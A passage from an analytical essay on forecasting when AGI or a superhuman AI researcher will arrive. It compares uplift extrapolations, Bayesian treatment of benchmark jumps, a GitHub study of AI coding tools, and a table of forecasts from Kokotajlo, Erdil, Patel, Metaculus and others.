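Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

A forecaster also has to ask whether a new training stage changed the slope of the trend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models have been gaining 8 points a year on an index and are 60 points short of a target. A year after a new stage arrives, they have gained 17 points. The stage may have given a single boost of 9 points or permanently raised the pace to 17 points a year, and one year of data can't show which. The remaining 43 points will take 5.4 years if the old pace resumes and 2.5 years if the new pace lasts.

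The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at a faster pace since reasoning models arrived, for longer than a single boost would last. Ivanov's results for open models also suggest that the later stages matter. But this doesn't show that the trend leads to AGI, because nobody knows which score would count as AGI, and an index can rise for years while an ability it doesn't test stays near zero.

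Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, try to avoid this problem by linking index points to research. They estimate how much each extra point increases the help AI gives to research, note that this increase has been growing, and extrapolate the trend to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They get December 2027, or July 2027 if automation began to matter only in the past year. Extrapolating the trend in the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gives late 2027, and doing the same with staff estimates of their own uplift gives mid-2028.

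The dates are close together, but much of the data behind them comes from Anthropic, so a flaw in its figures could affect several methods at once. The group's forecasts have also moved a good deal. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Updates in 2026 moved the dates earlier again. That August, Lifland's own forecast gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

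### How earlier last steps turned out

In December 2025 Patel listed abilities that people had once expected to be enough for AGI, including general understanding, reasoning and few-shot learning, which means picking up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could do this in 2020, and OpenAI found it surprising enough to put in the title of the paper. Reasoning models followed in 2024. Each was a real advance, but models still couldn't do most jobs. Patel admitted that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work.

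*AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) reports that around the release of GPT-4, some researchers already felt that something more was needed. Reasoning models and tool use came later, and the article raises the question of where the field would be if everyone had decided three years ago that nothing else was necessary. Leading researchers still disagree. The article quotes Dario Amodei, who extrapolates from the rate of improvement to 2026 or 2027, and Schulman, who says "it's hard to know what we need."

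The failure of every earlier candidate for the last step is weak evidence about how many steps remain, because if one had succeeded, nobody would still be asking whether AGI is near. The failures are more useful for showing how often a stage looks like the last one when it isn't. Schulman describes a cycle in which people declare a new model to be AGI, and after a month or so of use it begins to seem dumb.

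Bayes' rule shows why false alarms matter. In another invented example, a forecaster gives a new stage a 10% chance of being the last. A large benchmark jump is 90% likely if it is, and 60% likely if it isn't. After seeing the jump, the forecaster should give a probability of

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.14

The jump raises the estimate only from 10% to 14%, because an ordinary stage would probably have produced one too. If only one ordinary stage in ten produced such a jump, the estimate would rise to 50%. Forecasters should therefore look for results that an ordinary stage would rarely produce, such as a model learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience, or large gains in fields that developers left out of training.

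Forecasters have also erred by expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. In March 2025, Todd had predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better agent software would all keep delivering gains through 2028. So far they have, but Todd's figures for the end of 2026 were too low. A forecaster who relied only on the lesson that another obstacle always turns up would have underestimated how quickly models improved.

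*AI 2027* somewhat overestimated the pace of progress, though not on every measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. By November the same group judged that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

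### Code written and software released

Benchmark scores can rise because developers trained for the benchmark. The work people produce with the models is harder to inflate, and programming is the natural place to examine it, because training has worked better there than almost anywhere else.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They looked at three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Microsoft's internal records helped them identify when each developer began using a tool. They matched every user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the current year were probably using it privately.

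With all three tools combined (autocomplete, interactive agents, and agents that work alone), the number of lines of code rose about 17-fold. Commits, the bundles of changes that developers save, rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 30% rise in releases and the 140% rise in commits from autocomplete and interactive agents, which is still a large gap.

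The explanation in the study is that people still review, test and release the code. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This is the quantity that Kwa called σ, and it is lower than any value in Kwa's table. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), output at one stage is

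Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-assisted work that arrives and H is the human effort spent on it, both starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A rises eightfold, output rises by 26%, and an unlimited supply of AI work would still add only 26%. The gain shrinks again at every later stage that people have to complete.

More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover the good ones. The data can't show which.

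The study bears on the last-step claim because it shows that a training stage can greatly improve the skill it targets and still leave much of the job to people. However, it excludes software that companies write for internal use and measures quality only by ratings and downloads. The elasticity also describes tools that left reviewing and releasing to people. An agent that did both well would remove that bottleneck, and output could then rise suddenly, so a small effect today is poor evidence of what a better agent would do next year.

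Patel's December essay applies a similar test to revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would pay trillions for AI that could replace them. He put the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages. Three is closer, since OpenAI alone has revenue of about $20 billion, but the gap is huge either way. He rejects the reply that businesses adopt new technology slowly, because skilled immigrants find useful work at once and an AI of the same ability could read a company's files in minutes.

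The argument is persuasive about present models, but revenue could give little warning of a later advance. An AI could be excellent at AI research and mediocre at ordinary jobs, in which case revenue would look unimpressive until shortly before it found a better way of learning.

### Twelve forecasts

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people use "timelines" to mean different things. They may be referring to the date when an AI has some ability, when it affects the physical world, when it takes over AI research, or when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

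The table gives the event each forecaster had in mind. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's figures come from Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and Schulman's from 张. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Longterm Wiki holds a copy of the page from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. The last two rows come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts.

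| Forecaster and date of forecast | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it, gives no figure |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same event | Before 2029 | About 20% |
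| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Schulman, September 2026 | AI beats top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | In 3–4 years | Gives no figure |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if development doesn't slow | Within a year | About one in three |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if no one deliberately slows down | During 2027 | "Likely" |
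| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65%, depending on the author |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | First general AI devised, tested and publicly announced | April 2033 | 50% |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 50% |
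| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 | 50% |

The Metaculus figure predates most of 2026's progress, and the survey predates reasoning models. Metaculus also requires a public announcement, so a system a company kept secret wouldn't count.

### Tasks and occupations

The dates in the last two rows of the table are 69 years apart, though both come from the same survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The dates should be close, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Earlier rounds of the survey showed a large gap too. The wording alone changed the answer by more than most evidence could, possibly because people asked about occupations picture whole human careers, with duties that they don't think of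 as tasks.

This makes the survey easy to quote selectively. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the 2116 date to argue that independent experts are far more conservative than the heads of AI companies. Quoting the survey's 2047 date instead would give a different impression.

The event being forecast matters just as much when the forecasts come from one person. O'Neill told Patel that AI could do the work of a capable remote office employee, including month-long projects with colleagues, in about a year if it had good software interfaces, or in two years if it had to use a browser. He expected AI to take five to ten years to surpass top experts at all cognitive work. Millidge forecast three years for the remote employee and about five for surpassing the experts.

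Forecasts based on economic definitions can give even later dates. The speakers in the Epoch podcast forecast when economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett's median was 2035–2040, and the more cautious speaker's was 2055–2060.

The obstacles forecasters need to consider when judging a claim about a training stage depend on how they define AGI. A stage could be the last one needed for an AI that does well-specified office projects, even if several more are needed for an AI that learns any job.

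### What changed Patel's forecast

Patel's change of forecast in 2026 is a useful case because he published his reasons before and after it. In December 2025 he expected AGI in the next decade or two. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 2026 he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

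Models' progress in mathematics changed his mind most. By his account, they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problem in a school competition in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they began settling open problems, and one model solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He also cited METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

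Patel's view of what models lack hardly changed. Eleven days later, he said that current models are worse than humans at almost everything. He estimates that information technology is about 1% of the economy, and well-scoped coding is a small part of that.

Patel kept the same list of obstacles but changed his mind about how they might be overcome. He now thinks that automating AI research would soon lead to solutions for the rest. He therefore treats the obstacles as linked rather than nearly independent, and the invented example above shows how much such a change can shift a forecast date.

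The mathematical results support the argument's claim about ability much more than its claim about speed. Patel expects automated research to match the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one year. That progress took about six years, so research would have to go roughly six times as fast as it did then. METR estimates a speedup of about two times at Anthropic. No one has yet observed a sixfold increase, though Patel may be right that the pace will keep rising.

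Mowshowitz criticises such revisions for a different reason. He suspects many forecasters are correcting an earlier failure to react, and asks why they needed METR to believe what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months. By Bayes' rule, a report that matches what forecasters already expected should change their forecasts little. The AI Futures Project had a better reason to revise, because METR's figures imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and even the group's most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

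Fitting a model to one surprising number can shift its forecast too far. When Lifland and colleagues kept only runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2-fold for May, the predicted dates moved later, because many of the fastest runs grew too quickly to fit both.

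### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree less about next year's models than their forecast dates for full automation suggest. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he does not expect full automation until 2040.

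Erdil and Kokotajlo both attribute most of their disagreement to how likely they think a software-only singularity is. This is a feedback loop in which better AI keeps speeding up AI research without more chips or outside data. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the existing evidence can't support a high probability. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

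Kokotajlo argues that companies will fully automate AI research, which he considers slightly more likely than not in 2027 and possible in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal, and that as it does, the weaknesses of current models, including their need for so much data, will "melt away relatively quickly."

As an invented example, suppose two forecasters both gave a 75% chance that companies will automate AI research before 2029. If one gave a 75% chance that the feedback loop would then run far and the other gave 25%, their overall probabilities of both things happening would be 56% and 19%. They would predict the same events until research was automated, so good coding agents or another strong benchmark result couldn't settle their disagreement.

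A better test would be whether research keeps speeding up at a company whose computing power stays roughly constant. Existing data can't show this clearly, since AI companies keep buying chips. Lambert (2026) gives a reason for doubt. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* predicts that models will be superhuman engineers of large GPU systems within a few years. That would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". On this view, Kokotajlo's first step could largely come true even if his third didn't.

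Schulman and O'Neill disagree about a related premise, how hard it is to automate AI research. Schulman regards AI research as relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill thinks that automating it is basically equivalent to superintelligence, since it needs continual learning and the ability to combine very long histories of work. If O'Neill is right, automated AI research can't be what overcomes the other obstacles, because they have to be overcome before the research can be automated.

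### Forecasts from people who sell AI

The heads of AI companies gain investors, customers and recruits when people believe that AGI is close, but they also see unreleased models and internal results. A listener has to weigh that incentive against the inside information, and the best guide is the accuracy of the executives' past predictions.

Over the 18 months that Todd examined, company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. Independent AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. Discounting every company forecast would have made a listener less accurate. But the comparison covers mostly short-range predictions from a single period of unusually fast progress. Multiplying a company's "two years to AGI" by three would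 apply Todd's rule well outside the range of his data. A vague prediction of AGI is also easier to defend afterwards than a prediction of a test score.

Agreement among a company's staff is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters, because a thousand employees who read the same internal messages may provide only a few independent opinions. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of the leading laboratories and of San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI. Staff there were already anxious about the pace of progress a year earlier, and working among thousands of fairly productive AI agents has made them more anxious. Lambert recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not occur when predicted.

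People at the AI companies may know something outsiders don't. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch AI's Denain says that internal teams might see sharp improvements, for example in pretraining efficiency, before they appear in any model. He doubts that this explains the recent alarm, and the companies' published figures don't strike him as strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration is imminent. For instance, OpenAI's chart of rising spending on its coding agent may partly reflect researchers moving work there from ChatGPT, which the chart didn't count.

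Staff surveys can still be useful if their bias is steady. Anthropic's employees reported that their coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so u − 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If they had overstated u − 1 by a factor of two on both occasions, the true rise would be from 0.125 to 1.5, which is also twelvefold. A constant exaggeration therefore leaves the doubling time unchanged but inflates the present level. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 instead of the employees' 4. With 4, the same formula would put the Automated Coder 13 months away instead of 21, in September 2027 instead of May 2028. If employees' enthusiasm grew as the agents improved, the doubling time would be wrong too.

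A forecaster's commercial interest doesn't reliably predict which side they take. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two in Patel's debate, works for a company that sells AI, while Kokotajlo's group sells none and wants governments and companies to slow down. The group does have a different stake, since its public reputation rests on a scenario in which AI takes off in 2027. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, Anthropic reported that none of its research tasks had reached full autonomy, though a company about to sell shares in an AI boom would have reason to claim more.
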